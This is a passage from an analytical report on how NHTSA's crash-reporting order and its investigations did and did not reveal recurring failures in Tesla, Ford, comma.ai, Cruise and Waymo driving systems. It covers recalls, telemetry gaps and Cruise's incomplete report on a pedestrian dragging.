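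The published analysis does not compare these drivers with Tesla drivers who crashed with Autopilot off, so it cannot show how much Autopilot increased inattention. Drivers with Autopilot off may also have braked late. NHTSA could find a defect without knowing the size of Autopilot's effect, but a developer trying to fix the problem would want to know it.

### Crashes that Tesla did not hear about

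Tesla collects unusually good crash data, but NHTSA still found large gaps in it. A car can send data only if it has a cellular connection and the crash has not damaged its antenna. Tesla also mostly receives data for crashes that set off an air bag, a seat-belt tensioner or a mechanism that raises the hood to protect a pedestrian. NHTSA estimated from national data for 2021 that air bags deploy in only 18% of police-reported crashes. Its investigators found Autopilot crashes, some of them severe, that Tesla's telemetry had missed.

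The 18% figure covers cars of all makes, so it is not the share of Autopilot crashes that Tesla learned about. Tesla also receives some alerts when only the seat-belt tensioners fire, and customers report other crashes. But the figure suggests that a telemetry-based count would miss most minor crashes and some serious ones. It also makes Tesla's published safety statistics harder to interpret, because they typically measure miles driven per pyrotechnic deployment.

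The 2025 amendment ended the requirement to report a Level 2 crash just because a vehicle was towed. This brought Tesla's reporting requirements closer to what its cars detect, but only by excluding many of the crashes they miss.

Most of the other manufacturers NHTSA questioned learned about crashes mainly from customers. A ranking by number of reports would therefore have made Tesla look worse for having better telemetry. NHTSA avoided this by relying on the circumstances of the crashes, such as how long the hazard was visible.

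### The recall and whether it worked

NHTSA discussed its findings with Tesla in several meetings in late 2023. On December 12, Tesla filed recall 23V-838, which covered 2,031,220 vehicles across every model it had built with Autopilot. Tesla conceded that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". The remedy was a software update that added checks on drivers who used Autosteer away from controlled-access highways or approached traffic controls. According to Teslarati, drivers who repeatedly failed to show they were paying attention would eventually lose access to Autosteer.

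NHTSA closed the engineering analysis on April 25, 2024, and opened a recall query, RQ24009, the same day. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes of updated cars that fell into the same three groups. Most were reported under the Order, and none had a recorded injury. Part of the remedy worked only if the owner opted in, and drivers could easily reverse it. Tesla had also released other updates that seemed to address the same problems, and NHTSA wanted to know why they were not part of the recall.

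NHTSA had also tested updated cars. With the camera obscured, the warnings to the driver began at the same point as before the update, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). That is disappointing for an update meant to improve those warnings, but the test does not show how well they worked when the camera could see the driver clearly.

The 20 crashes show that the failures continued, but not whether they became rarer. NHTSA had kept about 18 crashes a month in the year to August 2023, compared with fewer than five a month in the four and a half months after the recall. These rates are not directly comparable, because the update took time to reach cars, some reports had probably not yet arrived, and NHTSA did not present the 20 as a complete count. NHTSA also did not publish how many miles drivers had covered on Autopilot before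 and after the update. The Order was much better at revealing that the problem persisted after the recall than at measuring how much the fix had helped.

By January 2026, 2,007,492 vehicles, or 98.8% of those recalled, had received the remedy, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That figure measures installation, which is easy when a carmaker can update cars remotely. It does not measure whether the remedy works. It is unclear whether NHTSA has since closed the recall query.

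### Ford BlueCruise

NHTSA also opened a preliminary evaluation of Ford's BlueCruise on April 25, 2024. BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain highways while a camera checks where they are looking. Two Mustang Mach-Es using it had recently hit stationary cars at night, killing one person in San Antonio and two in Philadelphia. Both Mach-Es were traveling at more than 70 miles per hour, and neither the drivers nor the vehicles braked or steered away.

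The agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis in January 2025. NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025) describes a design choice that helps explain the crashes. At 62 miles per hour or above (65 according to the NTSB), Ford's adaptive cruise control ignores stationary objects, because at long range its sensors may detect obstacles that are not there. Otherwise the car might brake hard for an overpass or a road sign, which is dangerous in traffic. Ford's engineers knew about this limit before either crash, but the owner's manual did not specifically mention it. A crash narrative would be unlikely to reveal such a rule, and a regulator can learn of it sooner by asking the manufacturer how the system works.

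NHTSA reviewed 32 crashes and 2,004 non-crash reports involving BlueCruise and Ford's simpler lane-centering system. It found four more frontal collisions with stopped or slow vehicles or other stationary objects, two of which involved Mach-Es with BlueCruise. All four BlueCruise crashes in the case, including the fatal ones, were reported under the Order, and NHTSA also learned of three of them from other sources.

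Many of the non-crash reports described cars that failed to slow for a stopped or slow vehicle until the driver braked hard or emergency braking intervened. Because the Order does not cover near misses, NHTSA got these reports from Ford's reply to its information request and from owners' complaints. They provided far more examples than the crashes did. NHTSA can evidently collect reports of near misses once an investigation is open, but it opened this one only after two fatal crashes.

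Reporting under the Order did not uncover those crashes, because Ford itself learned of them late and from outsiders. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary* (2026) explains why Ford's telemetry missed them. Ford's cars did not transmit whether an air bag had deployed. In Philadelphia, the car's emergency-call system called 911, but the crash data that reached Ford did not include whether BlueCruise was on. In San Antonio, the BlueCruise computer failed to record the crash. Without Ford's help, investigators could not have established that either car was using BlueCruise.

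From July 2021 through December 2025, Tesla filed 2,439 Level 2 crash reports, about 70 times as many as Ford, which filed 35. Yet Ford told NHTSA that 2.54 million of its vehicles had partial automation, more than the number of Teslas in the Autopilot recall. Tesla cited telemetry as the source for 83% of its reports, and Ford for two of its 35. The NTSB thought the gap was too large for differences in the systems alone to explain, though Tesla drivers may well use Autopilot more, and Autopilot may crash more often. It concluded that the Order's files probably do not capture all Level 2 crashes, and recommended that NHTSA require new cars with Level 2 systems to notify their manufacturer automatically of any reportable crash.

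The NTSB blamed both crashes primarily on the drivers. It found that the San Antonio driver was distracted, probably by the navigation screen, and relied too much on BlueCruise. It listed the car's inability to detect and respond to the stationary vehicle as a contributing factor. The Philadelphia driver had been drinking, was probably using a phone and was driving about 27 miles per hour over the limit in a work zone. The NTSB also faulted Ford in the Philadelphia crash for letting BlueCruise operate at that speed.

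Ford's driver monitoring used a different sensor from Tesla's, but drivers could similarly satisfy it without paying enough attention to stop in time. It warned drivers who looked away for five seconds, but a brief glance at the road reset the timer. It also could not distinguish a driver watching the road from one looking at a phone held in the same line of sight.

NHTSA was still investigating BlueCruise shortly before the NTSB met on March 31, 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tesla faces federal investigation into self-driving feature*. It is unclear whether the case has since closed or led to a recall.

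### comma.ai's openpilot

On September 21, 2026, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of an aftermarket driver-assistance system sold by the startup comma.ai. Owners attach the $999 device to the windshield and connect it to the car's electronics. It runs openpilot, open-source software that can steer, accelerate and brake. The investigation covers about 30,000 devices and five crashes into vehicles that were stopped, moving slowly or merging into the car's lane. Two of the crashes killed three people, and four injured a total of 11.

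NHTSA learned of the crashes from Order reports, a consumer complaint and contact with police, according to *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026). The agency listed report numbers for all five, and Lambert found four of them in the Order's public files. The fifth, one of the two fatal crashes, is missing from those files. NHTSA has not published which source first alerted it to each crash.

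The fatal crash in the public files happened in Louisiana in February 2026. A Toyota RAV4 hit an empty police car stopped in the left lane with its warning lights on, and two back-seat passengers in the Toyota died. IT之家's *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026), a Chinese news report, says the device was running FrogPilot, a modified version of openpilot made by other developers. If the modification caused the failure, this crash may not belong in the same class as the others, and comma.ai may be unable to fix it by updating its own software.

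Even with the original software, it can be hard to tell what failed. On some cars openpilot controls both steering and speed, but on others it only steers, and the manufacturer's cruise control does the braking. 汽车商业评论's *三人死亡，这家想做自动驾驶界“安卓”的公司被查* (2026), a Chinese trade article, also cautions that a device can be powered on without openpilot controlling the car. NHTSA has confirmed that the system was on or engaged in "multiple crashes", so it is unclear whether openpilot was controlling the car in at least some of them.

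Comma.ai warns that stationary vehicles in the lane can affect openpilot's cruise control, and it limits how hard the software can brake. Either could explain a collision with a stopped car, and both differ from Ford's rule about ignoring stationary objects at high speed. The three companies' systems all hit stopped vehicles, but probably not because of a single fault in detection. Tesla and Ford do seem to share a fault in supervision, because inattentive drivers could satisfy both companies' monitors. Comma.ai's devices also monitor the driver with a camera, so an obvious next step for NHTSA is to find out what that camera recorded before each of the five crashes.

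## Cruise and the report that left out the pedestrian dragging

NHTSA classified many of the Autopilot crashes using narratives that Tesla wrote, a method that works only if companies include the relevant facts. In October 2023 Cruise, General Motors' driverless-taxi company, filed two reports on a crash in which one of its cars hit a pedestrian, but neither report mentioned that the car then dragged her about 20 feet.

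Much of the evidence comes from investigations that Cruise paid for. It hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators and the engineering consultancy Exponent to examine the crash. Cruise (2024) published both reports, with parts of Exponent's redacted. Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 current and former staff and contractors but no regulators.

### The crash

At about 9:29 p.m. on October 2, 2023, a driverless Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light in downtown San Francisco. When the light changed, both drove into the intersection. On the far side, a pedestrian crossing against the signal walked across the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her at about 22 miles per hour without braking, carried her for 1.7 seconds and threw her into the Cruise car's lane.

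The pedestrian landed 0.78 seconds before the Cruise car reached her. The car started braking 0.25 seconds before impact, hit her at 18.6 miles per hour and ran over her with its left front wheel. It stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then drove on with her underneath, reaching 7.7 miles per hour. It finally stopped about nine seconds after first hitting her. She survived with severe injuries. The Nissan's driver fled.

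Exponent concluded that the Cruise car may have been unable to avoid hitting the pedestrian and that a reasonable human driver probably would have hit her too. It calculated that the car had to start braking no later than the moment she landed, 0.78 seconds before impact. But the Nissan had struck her 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did, so on those figures a car that braked as soon as it detected the first collision could have stopped in time. Cruise's software had predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian consistent with a collision, but it did not account for the possibility that a collision would throw her into the Cruise car's lane. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) argues instead that the car had several possible ways to avoid its initial impact with her.

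### Why the car moved again

The dragging had a separate cause. After a collision, Cruise's software either kept the car stopped or pulled it over, depending on what the car had hit, which part of the car was struck and how severe the impact seemed. Pulling over is often sensible because a car stopped in a traffic lane is a hazard.

The software inferred the point of impact from where it had tracked the object just beforehand. The pedestrian was lying on the ground, and the car's lidar (laser sensors) detected only a raised leg, bent toward the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. A side impact called for a milder response than a frontal one, so the car tried to pull over into the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. It was already in that lane, but its map mislabeled the lane's edge, and the software calculated that the car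 still had to move.

The software got the pedestrian's position wrong, and better recognition of pedestrians would not have fixed this. It failed to keep identifying her as a person, but that made no difference because, when choosing a response, it treated every object that was not a vehicle as a vulnerable road user.

A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected the legs only briefly and did not track them. The car stopped because one rear wheel's rotation had drifted out of step with the others, which the software treated as a vehicle fault. Cruise's chief executive reportedly told colleagues that the car could otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet or a full block, looking for a place to pull over. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* points out that Cruise could have prevented the dragging by making its cars wait, after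 hitting a pedestrian, for remote staff to confirm that it was safe to move.

The day after the crash, Cruise's engineers asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. Senior managers decided that the evidence did not justify it. Cruise paused driverless operations on October 26, two days after California suspended its permit. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), dated November 7, Cruise recalled the collision-detection software on 950 vehicles and said that a car with the updated version would have remained stationary.

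Cruise estimated that, without the update, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles, according to Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash*. Its cars had driven a little over five million miles in total. NHTSA could not reasonably have waited for a pattern, so it needed an accurate description of this one crash.

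### What Cruise knew and what it reported

Most of the relevant facts reached Cruise's staff within hours. The times below are from Quinn Emanuel's report.

| Time on October 3 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:14 a.m. | The car's full 45-second video becomes available, but staff receive no notification until 6:28 |
| 2:23 a.m. | Photos and videos from the scene, some showing a trail of blood, are in Cruise's incident database |
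| 3:45 a.m. | An engineer posts in a channel with 77 employees that the car may have moved with the pedestrian underneath |
| 6:00 and 6:45 a.m. | The crisis team and then senior leaders discuss the dragging |
| 9:05 a.m. | Staff prepare for a meeting with NHTSA, and a deputy general counsel calls the dragging the "biggest issue" |
| 10:30 a.m. | Cruise tries to show NHTSA the video, which stalls, and nobody mentions the dragging |
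| 1:40 p.m. | Cruise sends NHTSA the full video |
| 2:37 p.m. | Cruise files its one-day report, without the dragging |

*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) notes that the contractors who assisted the cars remotely seemed to know about the dragging almost immediately, while Cruise's crisis team had to work it out for itself the next morning. Cruise did not interview those contractors until more than a week after the crash.

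A paralegal, who said he did not know about the dragging, wrote the one-day report. He sent the draft to three colleagues for approval. Two of them, including the deputy general counsel, were lawyers who had been at that morning's NHTSA meeting. He had written that the Nissan "launched" the pedestrian in front of the Cruise car. This was changed to "deflected" in the final version, but nobody discussed adding the dragging.

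Haste cannot fully explain the omission, because Cruise repeated it in the ten-day report. The paralegal asked colleagues for any news about the incident, and about the pedestrian in particular. One replied "Unfortunately no", meaning only that he had heard nothing about her condition. The paralegal took this to mean there was no news about either, checked the incident database and reported that there were no updates. *Forbes* had published a local politician's account of the dragging several days earlier. Cruise's procedures required a second person to approve the ten-day report only if the paralegal wanted to change something.

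Cruise corrected the record on November 3, after General Motors urged it to. A Cruise lawyer had thought the correction unnecessary because the forthcoming recall report would cover the dragging. In that recall report, Cruise still told NHTSA that it had reported the crash on October 3 "in accordance with" the Order.

### Cruise's explanation

Cruise's staff said they had meant to disclose the dragging by showing regulators the video and answering questions about it. Some also thought the narrative only had to describe the collision itself. That reading is hard to defend, because the form calls for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details".

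The first part of the explanation is more credible. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video about an hour before filing the report, which suggests it was not trying to conceal what the video showed. That afternoon, Cruise also played the video, without technical problems, to San Francisco's police, fire and transportation officials, and confirmed that the car had moved with the woman underneath. Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, bad coordination and a fixation on correcting early news stories that had left out the Nissan.

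Some of the evidence is less favorable to Cruise. The company kept telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately after the impact, even after its senior leaders knew otherwise. One of the lawyers at the NHTSA meeting wrote afterward that the video had cut out before the car moved again, so Cruise knew that the agency had not yet seen the dragging. There is also some evidence that two senior employees were relieved when California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, did not notice the dragging.

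In November 2024 Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* from the U.S. Attorney's Office. The admission goes further than Quinn Emanuel's finding, but it was part of a settlement that let Cruise avoid a trial, so no court weighed the evidence of intent.

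Whether Cruise left out the dragging deliberately or carelessly matters a great deal for deciding on a punishment, but much less for finding recurring failures, because either kind of omission leaves the same gap in the data. Cruise's first two narratives said that another driver had thrown a pedestrian into a robotaxi's path, but omitted the dragging, the only part of the crash that involved the defect Cruise later issued a recall to fix. Anyone relying on those narratives might reasonably have set the crash aside.

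### How the omission came to light

Cruise controlled the car's recordings and gave different people different versions. Reporters saw a 21-second clip that ended at the moment of impact. NHTSA received the full video on the afternoon of October 3 because it had asked for a copy. The DMV received its copy on October 13, and the California Public Utilities Commission, which also regulates robotaxis, received its copy on October 19.

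Two people familiar with the video said the dragging was easy to overlook even in the full version, according to Insurance Journal's *GM's Cruise Owns Up to Robotaxi Mess* (2024). The car's second movement was more obvious. City officials noticed it and asked to see the video again, and a Cruise employee watching for the first time compared the moment to a "jolt of lightning".

On October 13 an NHTSA official told Cruise that the agency had learned of the dragging only from the video. The DMV said it had found out from another government agency. Cruise insisted that it had played the full video for the DMV on October 3, but a forensic check of the presenter's computer could not determine whether it had. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit on October 24, partly because of the omission.

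NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on October 16 into a different failure. It suspected that Cruise's cars took too little care around pedestrians, based on two reports under the Order and two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks. Cruise identified 1,113 conflicts with pedestrians, including five collisions, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025). In all five, the car had taken evasive action. NHTSA closed the case in January 2025, citing the recall of the post-collision software and the end of Cruise's operations.

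### Penalties and new reporting duties

In NHTSA's *Consent Order*, signed on September 26, 2024, Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million. NHTSA did not explain how it chose the sum, but it is close to today's maximum daily penalty multiplied by 54, the combined number of days that two reports went uncorrected. The criminal settlement added a $500,000 fine, a safety compliance program and three years of annual reports to prosecutors. Cruise also paid $112,500 to settle with the Public Utilities Commission, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. The loss of Cruise's permit to operate in San Francisco probably deterred other companies more than any of these payments.

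The consent order also required Cruise to submit a plan for describing its software's role in crashes objectively. For at least two years, it had to report every 90 days on:

- the number of vehicles it operated and the miles they traveled, by zip code;
- material software updates;
- known traffic violations, including those that did not lead to a citation;
- the measures it used to judge whether its operations were safe.

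The data on mileage and traffic violations, which the Order itself does not require, would have helped NHTSA find failures missing from Cruise's crash narratives. But Cruise ceased operations within four months, leaving little time to see whether the arrangement was useful.

NHTSA did less about the problem of companies writing their own narratives. Cruise reviewed all of its earlier reports under the Order and amended four to add details about the software or the incident. All four concerned low-speed crashes without severe injuries, which seldom attract reporters or city officials. NHTSA accepted Cruise's statement that the review was reasonable and made in good faith. It also released Cruise from civil penalties over every report filed up to that date, so the company could not be fined for omissions the review had missed.

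Quinn Emanuel recommended that a regulatory lawyer and either a senior engineer or the chief safety officer approve every report. This should prevent a paralegal from unknowingly leaving out something that a hundred colleagues know, but it would do little to stop a company that wanted to hide a failure. To detect deliberate omissions, NHTSA could request video and logs for a random sample of crashes and compare them with the narratives. Checking reports after companies file them would avoid the delays that NHTSA cited when it rejected independent verification.

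### Hard braking

NHTSA's other investigation of Cruise relied on a large number of mostly minor events. In December 2022, after reviewing reports under the Order, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of cars that braked too hard or became stuck. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024) counts 7,632 hard-braking events, identified by thresholds such as the rate of deceleration, whether or not the braking was appropriate. Cruise's cars had contributed to ten crashes reported under the Order. Four of these involved vulnerable road users and caused injuries.

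A single crash of this kind is weak evidence of a software fault. When someone runs into the back of a car that has braked, the obvious explanation is that they were following too closely, and the car may have had a good reason to brake. Several similar reports make a software fault more plausible, but almost all the events NHTSA went on to analyze came from Cruise and had not led to a crash. The agency also collected information from five other operators. By contrast, one full account of the dragging was enough to reveal a serious failure that thousands of reports of ordinary driving would probably not have revealed.

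In August 2024 Cruise recalled the software on 1,194 vehicles and gave three possible reasons for the unexpected braking. The system could mispredict the path of someone following closely, lose sensor precision at such close range, or react wrongly to a perceived risk ahead. These are arguably three failure classes with the same symptom. NHTSA closed the case that month, 20 months after opening it, partly because Cruise's data showed less hard braking after the software updates.

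The investigation also depended on Cruise's narratives. Cruise later amended four crash reports because they lacked necessary details, and one of those four was among the ten that NHTSA cited.

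## Waymo: collisions with gates and chains, and illegal passing of school buses

Cruise left the most important fact out of a report it had to file. Other failures never produce a report, because the Order covers only crashes. Since 2024 NHTSA has investigated two recurring problems with Waymo's cars. It learned mainly from reports under the Order that the cars were colliding with gates and chains, and from a video that they were illegally passing stopped school buses.

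### Where the 2024 incidents came from

The preliminary evaluation that NHTSA opened on May 13, 2024 (PE24-016) began with 22 incidents. Of these, 17 were crashes, all reported under the Order, and the other five came from public sources. Ten days later, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24016-1* (2024) expanded the list to 31, with 20 from the Order and 11 from posts on Reddit, X, YouTube and Instagram.

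The posts mostly covered behavior that no company had to report. They showed or described Waymo cars driving in the opposing lane, entering an unpaved area during road work and repeatedly leaving their lane while following a towed tree. NHTSA identified only one of the 11 as a crash. The posts can't be used to estimate how often this behavior occurred, because they depended on a bystander noticing the car and on NHTSA finding the post.

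The collisions with gates and chains injured nobody, but NHTSA was concerned because several of the crashes on its list involved "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid". In one report it cited, from Los Angeles in February 2024, an automatic gate started to close as the car approached, and the car's right side hit it at 8 miles per hour. These details come from Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-7308*, a copy on a website that republishes the Order's public files.

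Similar reports kept arriving during the investigation. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-8602* describes a gate in Scottsdale, Arizona, that closed against the side of a passing Waymo car that August. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-9561* describes a Waymo car waiting at a gate in Los Angeles in December. The gate arm rose for another vehicle, and the Waymo car then tried to go through too.

In all three reports the gate had been moving, so the software may have detected it but misjudged how it would move. A chain hanging still across an entrance is a different problem because it is thin and easy to miss. The narratives have enough detail to suggest this distinction but not to confirm it.

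### The pole and barrier recalls

The one crash among the social media posts led to a recall within three weeks. On May 21, 2024, a Waymo car without passengers was pulling over in a Phoenix alley when it hit a wooden utility pole. NHTSA had found a YouTube video of the crash by May 23. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) explains that such a collision could happen only if four conditions held at once:

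- the pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard road edge between the pole and the drivable surface;
- the perception software gave the pole a low "damage score", presumably an estimate of how much harm hitting it would do;
- the pole was in the car's intended path, for example because the car was pulling over;
- there was nothing else near the pole that the car would have avoided.

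Waymo changed how its software responds to poles and added the missing road edges to its maps. All 672 affected vehicles had both updates by June 6, sixteen days after the crash. Waymo could work out what went wrong from a single crash because it had the car's data. The Order contributed little here because, unless a vehicle needed towing, Waymo's report on the crash was not due until mid-June, after it had filed the recall.

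NHTSA took far longer to start investigating the barrier problem. The seven collisions with chains and gates that it cited happened between December 4, 2022, and April 25, 2024. Each would have looked trivial alone, but together they were enough for NHTSA to make barriers part of an investigation, about 17 months after the first collision. NHTSA has not said when it noticed the pattern, and fewer reports might have been enough if someone had been searching the narratives for gates and chains.

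NHTSA may have learned little from the reports that Waymo didn't already know. In its recall report, Waymo said its safety processes had previously identified these collisions as "an area for improvement", and that software updates were in progress when the investigation began. The public documents don't show whether the investigation sped up that work. The investigation did bring to light the nine further collisions in the recall report and put the problem on the public record.

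Recall dates are a poor guide to when a developer fixes a problem. Waymo began installing the improved software on November 7, 2024, and finished on December 26, but its Safety Board did not decide on a recall until May 1, 2025.

### What NHTSA had to ask for

The crash reports gave NHTSA a reason to investigate, but few of the facts it needed to identify a failure class. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24016-2* (2024) asked Waymo for:

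- miles driven with the system on, by month and area;
- the exact software version in each incident;
- the cause of each incident and the failure mechanism behind each kind of behavior;
- how Waymo had learned of each incident;
- the methods Waymo used to search its own records.

The last two requests let investigators judge how many incidents the company might have missed. The investigation had covered possible traffic violations from the start, and this letter defined them to include failures to follow instructions from police or first responders.

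NHTSA did not know the size of Waymo's fleet. It estimated 444 vehicles when it opened the case, but Waymo's pole recall four weeks later covered 672. In October 2025 it estimated 2,000 vehicles for the school-bus case, but the recall that December covered 3,067. Fleet growth may explain part of each gap, but an incident rate calculated from a fleet estimate that is a third too low will be about 50% too high.

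NHTSA had found 367 reports by the time it closed the case in July 2025, according to *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators*. Of these, 109 involved crashes, one of which caused an injury. The other reports, around 70% of the total, did not involve crashes, so the Order would not normally cover them.

But the two recalls that NHTSA cited when it closed the case, as Shepardson reported, both dealt with collisions. Neither covered driving into construction zones, which NHTSA had listed among its concerns in May 2024. In June 2026 Waymo issued a recall because its cars could enter freeway construction zones and keep driving at speed. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) says the software may either have put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards or have failed to recognize the zone.

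This fault may not have caused the earlier incidents, since at least some of them happened away from freeways. But NHTSA had evidence of similar behavior two years before the recall and closed the case without a remedy for it. According to NHTSA, Waymo had no fix ready when it announced the recall, so it restricted freeway driving while it developed one.

### Passing stopped school buses

On September 22, 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street next to a school bus that was letting children off. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out (a stop sign that swings from the side of the bus). The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near the children, and past the other side. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation (PE25013) on October 17 because of a media report about this one incident.

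Waymo later traced the behavior to a software release dated August 20, which reached most of its cars in mid-September. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars have features that keep them from blocking "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. The new release changed how the software predicted the behavior of other road users. As a result, a car that had stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to clear the road. Better detection would not have helped, because the car had already recognized the bus and stopped for it.

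Waymo found the first known case through its own monitoring. It is unclear whether this was the Atlanta incident, which happened on the same day, because Waymo described a car that slowed to 5 miles per hour and NHTSA described one that stopped. In October, Waymo's engineers found the cause while studying an increase in the rate at which its cars passed stopped school buses. The company installed a fix between November 5 and 17 and filed the recall on December 10. It knew of 12 citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

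NHTSA correctly inferred from Waymo's 100 million miles of driving that there had been other incidents, but most of those miles came before the faulty release. At two million miles a week, Waymo's cars had driven only about nine million miles between mid-September and the opening of the case. For software that changes this often, incidents should be compared with the mileage of the version involved.

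| | Utility pole | Gates and chains | School buses |
|---|---|---|---|
| First known incident | May 21, 2024 | December 4, 2022 | September 22, 2025 |
| How NHTSA learned of the problem | Online video | Reports under the Order | Media report |
| Time until NHTSA raised it with Waymo or opened a case | 2 days | About 17 months | 25 days |
| Fix installed across the fleet | June 6, 2024 | December 26, 2024 | November 17, 2025 |
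| Recall report filed | June 10, 2024 | May 12, 2025 | December 10, 2025 |
| Incidents in the recall report | 1 crash | 16 crashes | 12 citations |

NHTSA acted most slowly on the only problem it found through mandatory reports. This is partly because a car driving past children is more alarming than one that scrapes a gate, and partly because NHTSA already had an open case when the pole crash happened. But NHTSA can also justify an investigation immediately with a striking video, whereas it may have to wait for several similar reports before investigating an unremarkable crash.

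### Why the Order missed the school-bus violations

The Order does not count driving past a school bus's stop arm as a crash if the car hits nothing and does not contribute to another collision, however close it comes to a child. The probability that such an event meets the reporting threshold is zero, so better monitoring by Waymo or stricter enforcement by NHTSA would not have produced any reports.

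When a Waymo car does hit a child, the Order works as intended. A car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, on January 23, 2026, causing minor injuries, and NHTSA received the required report five days later. If the Order were the only source of information on school buses, NHTSA would have had to wait for a similar collision. (It has since declined to add near misses to the Order.)

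School districts provided the evidence instead. Buses in Austin, Texas, have cameras that record vehicles passing an extended stop arm. Austin's district documented 19 violations by Waymo cars and Atlanta's documented six, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026) reported that Austin's count had reached 20 by early January.

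Waymo does not control these cameras, which gives them a great advantage over crash reports. But they record only violations involving buses that have them, and someone has to review the footage and recognize the car. Austin's higher count may reflect more Waymo cars, more cameras or more diligent reviewers, so it does not show that the cars behaved worse there.

To fill the gaps, NHTSA sent Waymo *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) on December 3, asking for citations, letters from school districts and video of incidents that were not reportable under the Order. NHTSA also asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, which is a much better measure of exposure than miles because a robotaxi can drive many miles without encountering one.

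### Violations after the fix

Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop operating around the start and end of the school day. Waymo declined because it believed its software fixes were sufficient, according to *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (Axios, 2025). The company made a more modest claim, that the updates had "meaningfully improved" performance, in a quote in *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses* (Shepardson, 2025).

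According to TechYes' *Waymo school buses probe*, the district said that at least five violations happened after Waymo announced an update, and that another followed on December 1. The five may have involved cars still waiting for the new software, but by December 1 every car had it. A pause during school hours would have reduced the danger whatever the cause. Waymo took a similar precaution the following year when it restricted freeway driving.

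A violation in Austin on January 12, 2026, had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes a Waymo car that stopped for an oncoming school bus with its lights flashing and both stop arms out. The car sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while children were boarding.

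Even a fully effective recall remedy would not have prevented this incident. The remedy stopped the software from putting priority vehicles ahead of the duty to wait, but here the car acted on a wrong answer from a remote worker. The two failures would look the same on a list of violations, so an investigator needs the messages between the car and the remote worker to tell them apart. NHTSA had requested those messages in December. The NTSB is examining this case along with others in Austin and had not determined a probable cause when it published its account in March.

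Five other vehicles passed the bus at that stop. Waymo's Safety Board considered how often human drivers do this before deciding on the recall. The comparison with human drivers is relevant to whether Waymo's cars are safer, but less relevant to whether they have a defect, because a fault in shared software can recur in thousands of cars until the company fixes it.

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA replaced its evaluation with a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles. The agency had identified "a large number of reported incidents", most of them after November 17, 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). The total is not public, but Waymo linked 12 citations to the period before that date. If NHTSA counted those as 12 incidents, at least 13 must have come later to make up a majority.

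The fix could have greatly lowered the rate of violations even if the total rose, because Waymo's cars ran the faulty release widely for about two months, while NHTSA may have counted incidents for nearly a year afterward. The number of encounters with stopped school buses in each period would help show whether the rate fell, but neither NHTSA nor Waymo appears to have published it.

Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*). This is encouraging but weaker evidence than it sounds, because schools close for the summer and a citation requires a camera or a police officer to catch the car. Waymo's first known case of illegally passing a school bus did not lead to a citation.

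### Emergency scenes

In July 2026, NHTSA raised another failure without requiring that it had caused a crash. Its open letter to developers of driverless cars warned of a "clear pattern" of interference with police and other first responders (NHTSA, 2026). Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, called this a "functional insufficiency" and rejected the idea that emergency scenes were rare edge cases.

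A car on Autopilot that hit a parked fire truck would at least have damaged the truck. A robotaxi that blocks an ambulance may harm someone several streets away by delaying their treatment, and that harm would not make the event a crash under the Order.

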